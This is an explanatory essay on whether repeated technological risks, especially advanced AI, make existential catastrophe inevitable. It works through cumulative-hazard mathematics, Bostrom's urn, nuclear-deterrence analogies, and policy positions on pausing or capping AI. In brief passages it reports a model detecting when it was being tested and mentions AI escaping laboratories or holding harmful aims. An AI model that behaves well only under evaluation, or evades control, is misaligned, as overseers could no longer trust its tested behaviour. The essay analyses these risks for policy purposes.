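# Repeated technological gambles and existential catastrophe: the case for acting now, and what should trigger action

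## The argument and the dispute in outline

Existential risk researchers study how human history might end or go permanently wrong. Some argue that a civilisation which keeps accepting serious technological risks, without a plan to reduce them, will eventually suffer a disaster from which it cannot recover. They conclude that it should restrain dangerous development now. Many people accept much of this reasoning but reject the conclusion. Some of them want regulators to let development continue unrestrained until the technology has settled. Others want governments to specify now what observation will trigger restraint later. The argument predates present AI systems and also covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, but the current dispute is about advanced AI.

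### Terms

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. For a single person, the equivalent is death rather than a broken leg. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly separated "endurable" risks from "terminal" ones in *Existential Risks* (2002). His terminal risks for humanity are those that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He calls a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, extremely horrible but endurable, because humanity could still recover.

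A driver who habitually overtakes on blind bends can illustrate the other terms. Each time he overtakes, he accepts the risk once, and this is a *draw*. A society makes a draw when it accepts a new technological risk, such as by deploying a more capable kind of AI system; the word fits Bostrom's later picture of invention as pulling balls from an urn. The *hazard* is the probability that a single draw ends in the worst outcome, which is a fatal collision for the driver and an existential catastrophe for a society. If a lorry comes round the bend and brakes just in time, the driver has had a *near miss*, an event that could have been a disaster but was not, because of luck or a late safeguard. If the two vehicles scrape and the driver breaks his wrist, that is a *warning shot*, a harm that people survive and that shows a larger danger to those who could act on it. *Restraint* is any binding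 limit, such as a no-overtaking rule on that stretch of road. A *trigger* is an observation, agreed or proposed beforehand, on which restraint is to begin, as when the driver's family decides to take away his car keys if he gets one more speeding fine.

### The argument in five steps

1. Societies keep accepting serious technological risks, one after another.
2. Each acceptance carries some chance of a disaster from which humanity never recovers.
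3. Nothing now in place makes that chance shrink from one acceptance to the next.
4. So, unless something changes, such a disaster comes sooner or later.
5. So restraint should begin now.

Premise 1 is a claim about how people behave, and it is usually defended on economic grounds. Bostrom describes the reduction of existential risk as a global public good: everyone benefits whether or not they have paid, so markets supply too little of it. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, finds the same pattern among individual AI companies. Every week that one company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers, so none of them wants to slow down first. People who expect the technology to settle dispute the premise, because the series of draws may be short if new kinds of system become rare.

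Premise 2 is easy to accept because "some chance" could be one in a billion, so critics tend to dispute how large the chance is. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict human extinction from superhuman AI. A reviewer in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, names three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to make an AI system's aims match its developers' intentions, whether a system with the wrong aims would defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. A reader who gives hopeful answers to all three will still accept premise 2 but see no reason to hurry.

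For step 4 to follow, the "chance" in premise 2 also has to mean that at least some of the draws are in fact dangerous. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because people must decide on the best estimate they have at the time, and that is surely the right way to judge the decision. But a thousand draws that seemed dangerous and were in fact safe, as this one was, would have harmed nobody, so step 4 would not follow from them.

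The argument depends most on premise 3. If each draw is sufficiently safer than the one before, a society can keep drawing forever and still have a good chance of never meeting disaster. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, disputes the premise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, and argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. A defender of the argument can accept this, because the premise concerns what is in place now, and a risk that good choices could reduce stays as large as it was until somebody makes them. The remaining dispute is over whether anybody will make those choices, and in particular whether near misses and warning shots push governments and companies to do so.

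Step 4 follows mathematically from the premises, though "sooner or later" might mean ten years or ten thousand. Step 5 is the weakest step as written because it does not follow from step 4 alone. It also requires that restraint would lower the hazard, that it would do more good than harm, and that starting later would be worse than starting now. Those who want to wait deny the third claim because they expect later restraint to be better aimed. Those who want a trigger may accept steps 1 to 4 but replace "now" in step 5 with "when we observe this". Step 5 also raises the question of how much evidence should be enough to act.

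### Why irreversibility matters

Most safety rules were written after accidents. In January 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers traced it to a probable cause, worn wiring beside a leaking coolant line in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and built a new spacecraft. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon did so. The American aviation regulator investigates every aeroplane crash about as thoroughly, and it has kept fatal accidents below one in twenty million flight hours. Both examples come from *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a page of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, a column in The Irish Times, describes a similar case in medicine, where Britain's drug regulation of the 1960s followed the disaster caused by thalidomide, a sedative that led to severe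 birth defects.

This method works only if people survive the catastrophe and can find its cause. Bostrom objects that with existential risks, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." He points out that human instincts about danger, and the institutions built on them, come from long experience with earthquakes, epidemics, industrial accidents and wars, all of which most of humanity survived. A clean record also offers little reassurance, because only a society that has so far escaped catastrophe can consult its record.

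Bostrom grants that some existential risks have smaller counterparts. Minor meteor strikes, for example, help astronomers estimate the odds of a major one. If AI disasters also come in graded sizes, societies can learn from the small ones, which would undermine premise 3. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI disasters do not come in graded sizes. In their view, an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence, meaning a system far beyond human ability, does not destroy a tenth of the planet. They add that developers cannot trace an AI's misbehaviour to a specific fault, as engineers can with a worn wire, and so would learn little even from an accident that everyone survived. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei is much more hopeful about how much people can learn from current models. Neither side can point to a settled case, because no AI accident so far has been large enough to test the claim.

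### What "acting" can mean

Proposals for acting on AI risk range from paperwork requirements to bans, and each needs its own kind of evidence. People often argue about them as though they were a single proposal.

| Measure | What it demands | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Developers tell the authorities or the public what risks they foresee and what has gone wrong | A plausible danger that outsiders cannot see for themselves |
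| Outside testing | Independent experts examine a system before its release, or earlier | A plausible danger, and tests able to detect it |
| Required delay | A developer holds back a release or a training run for a set time | Reason to think the extra time would expose or mend a fault |
| Cap on computing power for AI research | Developers stay under a ceiling, which may rise slowly | Signs that capabilities are outrunning safeguards, and that computing power drives the growth |
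| Temporary pause | Developers stop building more capable systems until a stated condition holds | Reason to think the next step itself could be dangerous and that present safeguards would fail |
| Prohibition | Nobody builds the technology | A strong case that no available safeguard would work, and that the danger outweighs the benefits forgone |

Strictly speaking, the first two rows are restraint only if somebody can block a system because of what they find. Amodei's proposals for American law would let a regulator block the sale of a model that proved too dangerous in testing, according to UA.News in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

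ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from December 2026, distinguishes a delayed release from a cap. When a laboratory holds back a finished model for months of safety tests, the public gets it later, but capabilities inside the laboratory grow as fast as before. A cap on computing power, or on the use of AI to automate AI research, slows that growth. A release delay therefore suits a danger that arises when customers use the product, but it does little about a model that thieves could steal from the laboratory or that might escape from it.

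However, caps on computing power become less effective as AI developers learn to do more with less. Rodriguez compares them to a limit on the fuel a car may burn, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and reportedly needed only a fraction of the computing power.

A pause can also apply to data centres rather than models. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in June 2026, would stop the construction of new data centres until legislation protects the public from AI-related dangers. NDTV reported in *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) that the bill had gone to congressional committees and had not become law. A laboratory result could not lift this pause, because it would end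 only when such legislation passed.

Yudkowsky and Soares take the most restrictive position, that humanity should not build superintelligence. Even so, Rodriguez notes that if development of more powerful models stopped tomorrow, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would still work exactly as they do today, and businesses could keep finding uses for them.

Whether there is enough evidence to act depends on the action. A reporting rule imposes little burden, and a legislature can repeal it the next year if the danger proves imaginary. A mistaken prohibition would deprive people of whatever cures and wealth the technology would have brought in the meantime. A legislator can therefore consistently think today's evidence ample for compulsory testing and far too thin for a ban. Mild measures also help legislators decide on harsher ones, because incident reports and outside tests produce much of the evidence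 they would need.

How much harm the harsher measures would do is also uncertain. Opponents of an American slowdown usually count the loss of the country's lead over China among its main harms. ChinaTalk's analysis estimates that Chinese developers trail by six to seven months, and would trail by thirteen to fourteen if they could not follow American work so closely. It concludes that a slowdown threatens the lead less than many people suppose. If that is right, a cap can be justified with less evidence of danger than its opponents ask for.

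Much also depends on who must supply the evidence. Most of the table assumes that a regulator must show danger. Rodriguez describes a scheme in which the developer must instead show safety, as a skyscraper's builders must prove the structure sound before they add floors. She doubts that anyone can yet do this, because testers found that OpenAI's model Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in those tests hard to interpret.

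### Three positions

In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows where the critical thresholds in AI capability lie, so a society that waits for certainty may get it only by crossing one. They want to halt frontier development, meaning work on the most capable systems, because of the warnings we already have.

*Wait until the technology settles.* Rules written while a technology is changing fast will probably target the wrong danger, and they give up real benefits to prevent conjectural harms. Regulators should wait until trends are steady enough to show what needs restraining and how.

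Governments and developers should agree now on an observation that will trigger restraint, such as an AI system's ability to perform a specified dangerous task, and on what restraint will follow. Development can continue until then, and nobody has to settle the whole argument about AI risk during an emergency.

The Irish Times column sketches three futures that help show where these positions differ. In the first, the fears prove grossly exaggerated, and waiting was the least burdensome policy. In the second, a survivable disaster leads to strict regulation, as thalidomide did; people die because of the wait, but society recovers and learns. In the third, a true catastrophe, waiting fails, early restraint succeeds if restraint can work at all, and a trigger succeeds only if the agreed observation comes while there is still time to respond. Much of the disagreement is about how likely the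 third future is and whether there would be warning of it.

Philosophers and forecasters had argued about this for years before the heads of the laboratories joined the dispute in September 2026. Amodei called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. President Trump refused, saying at an event in Washington that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology, as Mint reported in *Trump vows to never stifle AI*. His administration has relied on a voluntary accord with the companies, which agreed on 3 December to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

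## The argument that repeated gambles end in catastrophe

The step from repeated risks to eventual catastrophe is elementary probability, but it holds only under a condition that people who use the argument often leave out.

### How small hazards add up

Suppose that every draw carries the same hazard, p, and that the outcome of one draw has no effect on the next. A society survives one draw with probability 1 − p. To survive two it must get through both, which happens with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and it gets through n draws with probability (1 − p)^n. Cumulative risk is the remainder:

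cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With a hazard of 1% per draw, the cumulative risk of catastrophe is just under 10% after ten draws, passes 50% at the 69th, and reaches about 63% after 100 and more than 99% after 500. Adding the hazards over 100 draws would give 100%, which is too high because a society can perish only once. Cutting the hazard to 0.1% moves the 50% point from draw 69 to draw 693, but the cumulative risk still approaches 100% if the society keeps drawing.

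Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer and co-inventor of public-key cryptography, applied this reasoning to nuclear deterrence in *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (1985). He started from Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers, a player has about a two-thirds chance of dying within six pulls and a 97% chance within twenty. Before 1945, the world could enter a global war and come out again, as it did in 1918. Hellman assumed that it could not come back from a nuclear war, so a single failure of deterrence would be final.

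In repeated Russian roulette, adding empty chambers to the revolver only prolongs the game, on average. Hellman, in *Nuclear War*, imagined a revolver with 600 chambers. Somebody who pulled the trigger once a day might live for several years, but would have about a 5% chance of dying in the first month. He counted every false alarm, stray missile and small war as a pull of the trigger. He therefore argued that halving the arsenals would not be enough and that nations had to give up war altogether.

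How soon a catastrophe is likely depends on p, and informed people disagree enormously about its value. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives forecasts of the yearly probability that a genetically engineered pandemic kills everyone. For a future "time of perils", in which such pandemics are more likely than now, specialists put it at 0.0228% and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, at 0.0002%. If these hazards stayed constant, the chance of extinction would reach 50% after about 3,000 years on the specialists' figure and about 350,000 years on the superforecasters'. Both groups can therefore accept the formula and still disagree about whether action is urgent.

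### When the hazards shrink

If the hazards differ from draw to draw, with values p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, a society survives them all with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…, and it has some chance of surviving for ever if the hazards add up to a finite number and none of them is 100%. If their sum grows without limit, that chance is zero.

If a draw has hazard p, the chance of surviving it is 1 − p, which is never larger than e^(−p). The chance of surviving every draw is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum of the hazards, which falls to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, then after some draw the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. The chance of catastrophe in the later draws cannot exceed that remaining sum, so a society that gets that far has at least an even chance of never meeting disaster.

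Three patterns of hazard give very different chances of survival:

| Hazard | After 10 draws | After 100 | After 1,000 | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 10% divided by the number of the draw (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%…) | 74% | 59% | 47% | 0% |
| 10%, halving at every draw | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In the middle row the hazard falls at every draw and approaches zero, but catastrophe is still certain eventually. It could take an extremely long time, since a society would have about a one in ten chance of reaching its five billionth draw. In the bottom row the hazards add up to 20%. The society probably survives for ever, but it runs a 19% risk of catastrophe, nearly all of it in the first three draws. An avoidable catastrophe can therefore be much more urgent than an inevitable one, which may be of no practical concern.

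Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues worked out the same distinction for deterrence in *The Probability of Nuclear War* (1989). If the yearly probability of war falls by a constant proportion, the probability that war ever comes stays below 1, whatever the starting level. If the yearly probability doesn't fall, or if the proportional reduction itself dwindles at a constant rate, the probability that war ever comes goes to 1. They found the rate of reduction especially important. For example, if the yearly probability starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every year, the eventual risk is 9.5%. If it falls by only a hundredth every year, the eventual risk is 63%.

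Hellman overstated the argument in 1985 when he wrote that war was inevitable so long as its probability stayed above zero, even if the probability varied over time. The halving hazard never reaches zero, yet it leaves an 81% chance of survival. His conclusion holds only if the hazard stays above some fixed positive level or declines as slowly as it does in the middle row. The same correction applies to the general argument, whose third premise should be that nothing now in place makes the hazards fall *fast enough*.

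The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term *existential security* for "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". According to *What is existential security?* (Aird, 2020), the yearly risk need not reach zero, but it must either keep falling or be extremely low and roughly stable. Strictly, neither is enough to rule out eventual catastrophe. The risk can fall too slowly, and a stable risk of one in a million a year gives only even odds of lasting about 700,000 years, though most people would accept that.

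*What is existential security?* describes two ways risk might decline. Better institutions and a better understanding of risk protect many later centuries as well as the present one, so risk could fall over time even if effort stayed constant. Technology might also reach a ceiling, after which people would stop introducing new dangers.

### The urn of inventions

The formula requires a hazard but does not specify its source. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many white balls and some grey ones. It has not yet drawn a black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they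 cannot un-invent a technology.

To illustrate a black ball, Bostrom imagines that anybody could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. In reality, building an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In Bostrom's scenario, a government could close physics departments and confiscate glass, but other scientists would rediscover the method and somebody would use it. When Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew whether a nuclear explosion would be that easy to set off.

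The *vulnerable world hypothesis* holds that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from that. The argument here needs a stricter version, which Bostrom also mentions, about existential catastrophe. Evidence for the milder version does not establish the stricter one.

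Bostrom describes the present world order as a "semi-anarchic default condition" with three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everybody condemns. No mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, especially when countries see vital security interests at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act from self-interest, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it.

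He then describes four ways in which a technology could exploit these weaknesses.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that members of the apocalyptic residual carry it out | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it | A nuclear stand-off in which whoever strikes first survives almost unharmed |
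| 2b | A great many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the combined harm is devastating | Ordinary emissions that warm the planet by 15 or 20°C |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people judge it worth using | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter |

AI could belong to any of these. A system that helps a lone attacker design a virus would be Type 1, while an arms race between states would be Type 2a. A superhuman system that nobody realised had dangerous aims might be Type 0, but Bostrom insists that this applies only if its developers would have gone ahead even without competitors. If the Manhattan Project's leaders had calculated a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question, they might still have tested the bomb for fear that Germany would get one first. That would have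 been a failure of coordination, which better information alone would not have fixed.

Type 0 also depends on how far people can trust their own calculations. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield about 6 megatons because they assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. It did contribute, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the earlier one about the atmosphere.

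In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue more generally that an expert's calculated probability holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound, using safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. Suppose a safety case puts the danger at one in a billion, but one such case in a thousand contains a serious flaw, and the disaster happens in one in a thousand of the flawed cases. The real danger is then about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure. Increasingly reassuring safety cases would therefore not show that the hazard was falling fast enough unless the assessors' error rate was falling too.

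The urn and the formula are slightly different models. If the urn holds 1,000 balls and one is black, each safe draw raises the chance that the next ball is black, from one in 1,000 at the start to one in 100 after 900 draws. If the urn is bottomless and black balls become rare quickly enough, a society may never draw one. Bostrom writes that continued research will eventually bring out a black ball if there is one, which is true of the finite urn but not necessarily of the bottomless one.

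His conclusions are more cautious than the urn metaphor suggests. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation is not necessarily doomed, because his definition allows for escape through far stronger policing and global governance. He rejects a general halt to technology because it is unrealistic and because permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe, but he favours forgoing particularly dangerous lines of research.

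Engler and Fischer (2024), in *Drawing blanks and winning*, try to estimate the risk of drawing a black ball from Bostrom's urn, arguing that somebody needs to assess the danger if he is right. Any such estimate is difficult because the data include no black balls.

### What a record of survival proves

How strongly 100 draws without a catastrophe suggest that drawing is safe depends on what one believed beforehand. Suppose somebody starts with no idea of the hazard and treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). Averaged over those values, the chance of surviving n draws is 1/(n + 1), which is 1/101 for 100 draws and 1/102 for 101. Dividing the second by the first gives a 101/102 chance that a society with 100 safe draws behind it survives the next one. The hazard of that next draw is therefore 1/102, or just under 1%.

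The chance of surviving another 100 draws is 101/201, or about 50%. Treating 1/102 as a fixed hazard would give only 37%, which is too low because each further safe draw would be evidence that p was low. The estimated hazard falls as the record grows because people learn more about p, even though the technology has not become any safer.

The uniform prior favors pessimists because it gives hazards below 1% only a 1% probability, and hardly anybody believes that about invention in general. Another standard prior, which puts more weight on values near 0 and near 1, roughly halves the estimated hazard of the next draw, to 1/202. Under almost any reasonable prior, a long record can exclude large hazards. A society that faced a 3% hazard per draw would survive 100 draws less than 5% of the time. With a 1% hazard it would survive 37% of the time, so 100 safe draws do little to exclude a hazard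 of that size.

Ord uses this kind of inference for natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes. Humanity has lasted about 2,000 centuries, and he said in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) that the natural risk could not have been 1% per century. At that rate, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be about two in a billion. He puts the natural risk for the next hundred years at one in 10,000. The inference works because the record is long and the supply of asteroids has barely changed. Powerful AI systems, however, have a short record, and each new one differs from earlier ones in the respect that worries people.

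Nuclear deterrence lies somewhere between. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* counts 66 years of deterrence, starting in 1955, without a nuclear war between nuclear powers. Elsewhere Hellman puts the yearly risk at about 1%, with a range of 0.3% to 3%. The chance of 66 years without such a war would be 82% at the bottom of that range and 13% at the top, so the record fits the whole range reasonably well. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hellman rules out a risk of 1% a day, because war would then be almost certain within a year. He also rules out one in a million a year, because deterrence would then be expected to last about a million years. He may be right about the second figure, but the record alone does not rule out a risk that low.

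Hellman makes a stronger case by looking at near misses. Before July 2000 the supersonic airliner Concorde had never had a fatal accident, but its tyres failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than one failure in ten punctured a fuel tank. That month a burst tyre ruptured a tank, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. Hellman argues that engineers could have estimated the danger beforehand from these partial failures. He treats episodes such as the Cuban missile crisis, in which President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, as partial failures too. This method is better than counting the years without a catastrophe, but it relies on a chain of judgements in place of the missing statistic. An earlier calculation by Hellman, based on a single way in which deterrence could fail, put the risk at 0.02% to 0.5% a year.

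Extinction would leave no one to consult the record, so any observer will find a record of survival, whether the hazard was 1% or 50%. Some people conclude that survival is no evidence about the size of the hazard. If they are right, someone with the uniform prior should learn nothing from 100 safe draws and should still put the chance of catastrophe on the next draw at one half.

Their opponents reply with the example of a prisoner who faces fifty marksmen, hears fifty shots and finds himself alive. Although he could never have observed his own death, he has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. The two sides disagree about whether people should treat their own existence as something that might not have happened. If they should, survival is evidence that hazards are low, because people are more likely to exist in a world with low hazards. Survival is not evidence of this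 if people should take their existence for granted and ask only what they would then see. The prisoner example makes the first approach seem more sensible, but the question remains open.

In practice, the dispute matters only for disasters that leave no observers. A nuclear war with survivors would appear in the historical record, so its absence is evidence on either view. The absence of smaller AI accidents would also be evidence, if small accidents resemble large ones.

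### Unequal and connected draws

An obvious objection to the formula is that real draws are not equally risky. Hellman thinks that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis carried more than a tenth of all the risk of nuclear war in 66 years. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) estimates that the world was pulling the trigger in Russian roulette once every fifteen years before the war in Ukraine, and once a year during it. Hellman still uses a constant yearly risk for future years because nobody can predict which ones will be bad.

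The society still faces a high cumulative risk if some draws are more hazardous than others. If 100 draws each carry a 1% hazard, cumulative risk is 63%. If 99 of them carry 0.5% each and the last carries 50.5%, the average hazard is still 1%, but cumulative risk is 70%. Uneven hazards matter more for policy, because a legislature could remove much of the risk by restricting only a few draws.

Dependence between the draws is a more serious problem for the argument. Nye (2022), in *Is Nuclear War Inevitable?*, points out that the likelihood of nuclear war depends on both independent and interdependent probabilities. Multiplying the survival chances is still correct if each hazard is the probability of catastrophe given everything that has happened so far, but the result may be very different from the one for independent draws.

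Someone might think there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is harmless and a 50% chance that every new system carries a 2% hazard. The hazard of the first draw is then 1%, as in the original example. But after 100 draws the cumulative risk is 43% instead of 63%, and it can never exceed 50%, because there is a 50% chance that there was never any danger. Much of the uncertainty about AI is of this kind, since people doubt whether superhuman systems would have harmful aims at all. Compounding that doubt over many systems does not make catastrophe certain. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that an eventual risk of 50% is enough to justify restraint, but would then be giving up the claim that catastrophe must come.

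### Inventions that make later ones safer

One invention can make later ones less dangerous, which the urn metaphor leaves out because the colour of every ball in an urn is fixed in advance. Advances in medicine, for example, make a future virus less dangerous, and better monitoring of outbreaks would help further. If enough inventions work like this, a society that stops developing new technology may miss out on protection it needs.

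Bostrom accepts much of this. He proposes that societies slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection comes first. This requires some ability to tell which technologies are dangerous before developing them, which he represents in the urn as balls whose textures give a clue to their colour. He also imagines strings between the balls, because one invention can lead to others, and a crowd of prospectors reaching in together. Selective restraint is difficult with so many prospectors, since any of them can pursue a technology that the others leave alone.

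Protective inventions must also lower the hazard by enough. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who would willingly destroy civilisation might reduce Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because one such person is enough if the technology is sufficiently destructive. Some weapons may also remain far easier to build than to defend against. Extra time helps against those for a while, but there is no reason to expect the hazard to keep shrinking. The objection therefore refutes the idea that more technology always means more danger, but it does not show that the hazards add up to a finite number. Its supporters would have to show that for each kind of threat.

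### Dangers that a society passes through

Some risks accumulate for as long as a society stays in a dangerous condition. Every year with large nuclear arsenals on alert adds a little to the chance of war. Other risks arise from a change and end once the change is complete. Before the first atomic test, scientists had to consider whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but they did not have to consider it again for later tests of the same kind.

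If the danger from AI lies entirely in the first superhuman system, cumulative risk stops growing once humanity has survived that system's arrival. A limited number of such transitions cannot make catastrophe certain unless one of them is certain to be fatal. The argument then no longer shows that catastrophe will eventually happen, but it keeps most of its force, because a single transition with a 10% chance of catastrophe is more dangerous than ten gambles with a 0.5% chance each. Whether the benefits could justify such a large gamble is a separate question.

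The defender can add that a transition may create a permanent risk. Once people know an easy way to build a terrible weapon, somebody might build and use one in any later year. AI may also involve many transitions, if every large gain in capability creates problems that the previous system did not have.

The distinction matters most for deciding whether to speed up technological development. The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell model a world in which the hazard per period depends on the level of technology. Catastrophe is inevitable in their basic model unless higher levels eventually bring the hazard down towards zero. If they do, faster progress means fewer years at the dangerous levels. A society that spends 50 years at a hazard of 1% a year has a 39% risk of catastrophe, compared with 22% if it gets through in 25 years. Prosperity can also lower the hazard directly,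 since richer people are more willing to pay for safety. Risk may then rise at first and fall later. Aschenbrenner and Trammell conclude that concern for long-term survival should typically favour faster technological development.

That conclusion depends on how well safety spending works. A commenter in the online discussion of the philosopher David Thorstad's essay *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* points out that Aschenbrenner's original model seems to depend on safety research lowering risk exponentially and quickly. The work with Trammell also assumes that a planner decides how much the whole society will pay for safety, but AI companies in a race have no such planner.

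Moving faster does not reduce the danger of a transition itself, either. If a society will build the same ten risky systems regardless, building them in five years instead of fifty does not change the number of gambles, and it gives engineers less time to make each system safe. The economists' result is a good reason not to stay in a dangerous condition for long. It supports haste with AI only if most of the risk comes from the years spent living with imperfect systems rather than from building the next one.

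### If the danger never ends

In his own objection, Thorstad accepts the pessimist's premises and argues that they undermine the conclusion. In his simplest model, which he takes from Ord and Tom Adamczewski, every century of human existence has the same value and the same risk, r. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, survives through the second with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected number of future centuries is the sum of these probabilities, (1 − r)/r.

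If the risk of existential catastrophe is 20% a century, humanity's expected future is four centuries. Removing all the risk from this century alone would raise that to five. At a risk of 1%, it would raise the expected future from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century whatever the level of risk, because humanity faces the same odds again once the safe century ends.

The belief that the hazard will never fall is hard to reconcile with the belief that restraint now would secure an immense future. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad discusses a scenario of Bostrom's in which humanity lasts another billion years. He objects that writers consider cumulative risk when they should consider the risk in each period. For humanity to have an even chance of lasting that long at a constant hazard, the risk would have to be about one in 14 million per century. Ord's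 estimate of natural risk alone is more than a thousand times higher.

The usual reply is that the present is exceptional, a "time of perils" with a high hazard now and a low one later. If this century's risk stays at 20% but the risk falls to 0.1% in every century afterwards, the expected future is 800 centuries. Removing this century's risk raises it to 1,000, a gain of 200 centuries instead of one. This gain depends on the later fall in risk, so an advocate of restraint has to explain what would cause it. A ten-year pause that leaves all the later hazards unchanged gains about ten years. Those years still matter to the people alive during them, and people can care about billions of deaths without counting future centuries. The gain is far larger if the pause gives engineers time to find a lasting way to control powerful AI systems, because that would lower every later hazard as well.

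### Amodei's objection to the dice

Amodei rejects the picture of "grim cosmic dice". In his November 2026 essay, he says that the odds of misuse depend on the safeguards that developers build and test. The odds of losing control of a system depend on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they choose, or are legally required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He also expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defences against badly built ones. He writes that the risks can never be precisely zero, but that "we can make them very small".

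Even a very small risk of catastrophe accumulates when it is taken repeatedly. Suppose that twelve developers each deploy four new systems a year, and that every deployment has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. The cumulative risk is then nearly 5% after one year and 38% after ten. This calculation assumes that the risk per deployment is fixed, which is the easiest version of the argument to attack, because good choices can lower the risk. But for those choices to keep humanity safe in the long run, they must keep lowering it, or the dangerous deployments must end.

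The choices must also be good at nearly every company and in nearly every country able to build such systems, because one careless developer can account for most of the total hazard. Amodei relies partly on a "Race to the Top", in which safer companies attract better staff and their competitors copy them. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, though interest does not necessarily reduce the hazard. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so his company benefits from the theory, and he acknowledges that commercial pressure in the other direction is very real.

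Amodei does not think present choices are good enough to continue at full speed. He opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, but wants the industry to slow down at "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". That implies a time of perils, a dangerous period followed by a safer one. This view is right only if methods of controlling AI improve faster than AI systems become dangerous, and the improvement outlasts the slowdown.

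## The case for acting before there is proof

Amodei's plan for a slower pace assumes that developers will be able to tell how dangerous each new system is. Many people who want immediate restraint doubt this. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He chose this figure, which he does not claim is precise, because several of the most basic disputes about AI remain open, and he expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course. He therefore wants a pause in AI development now.

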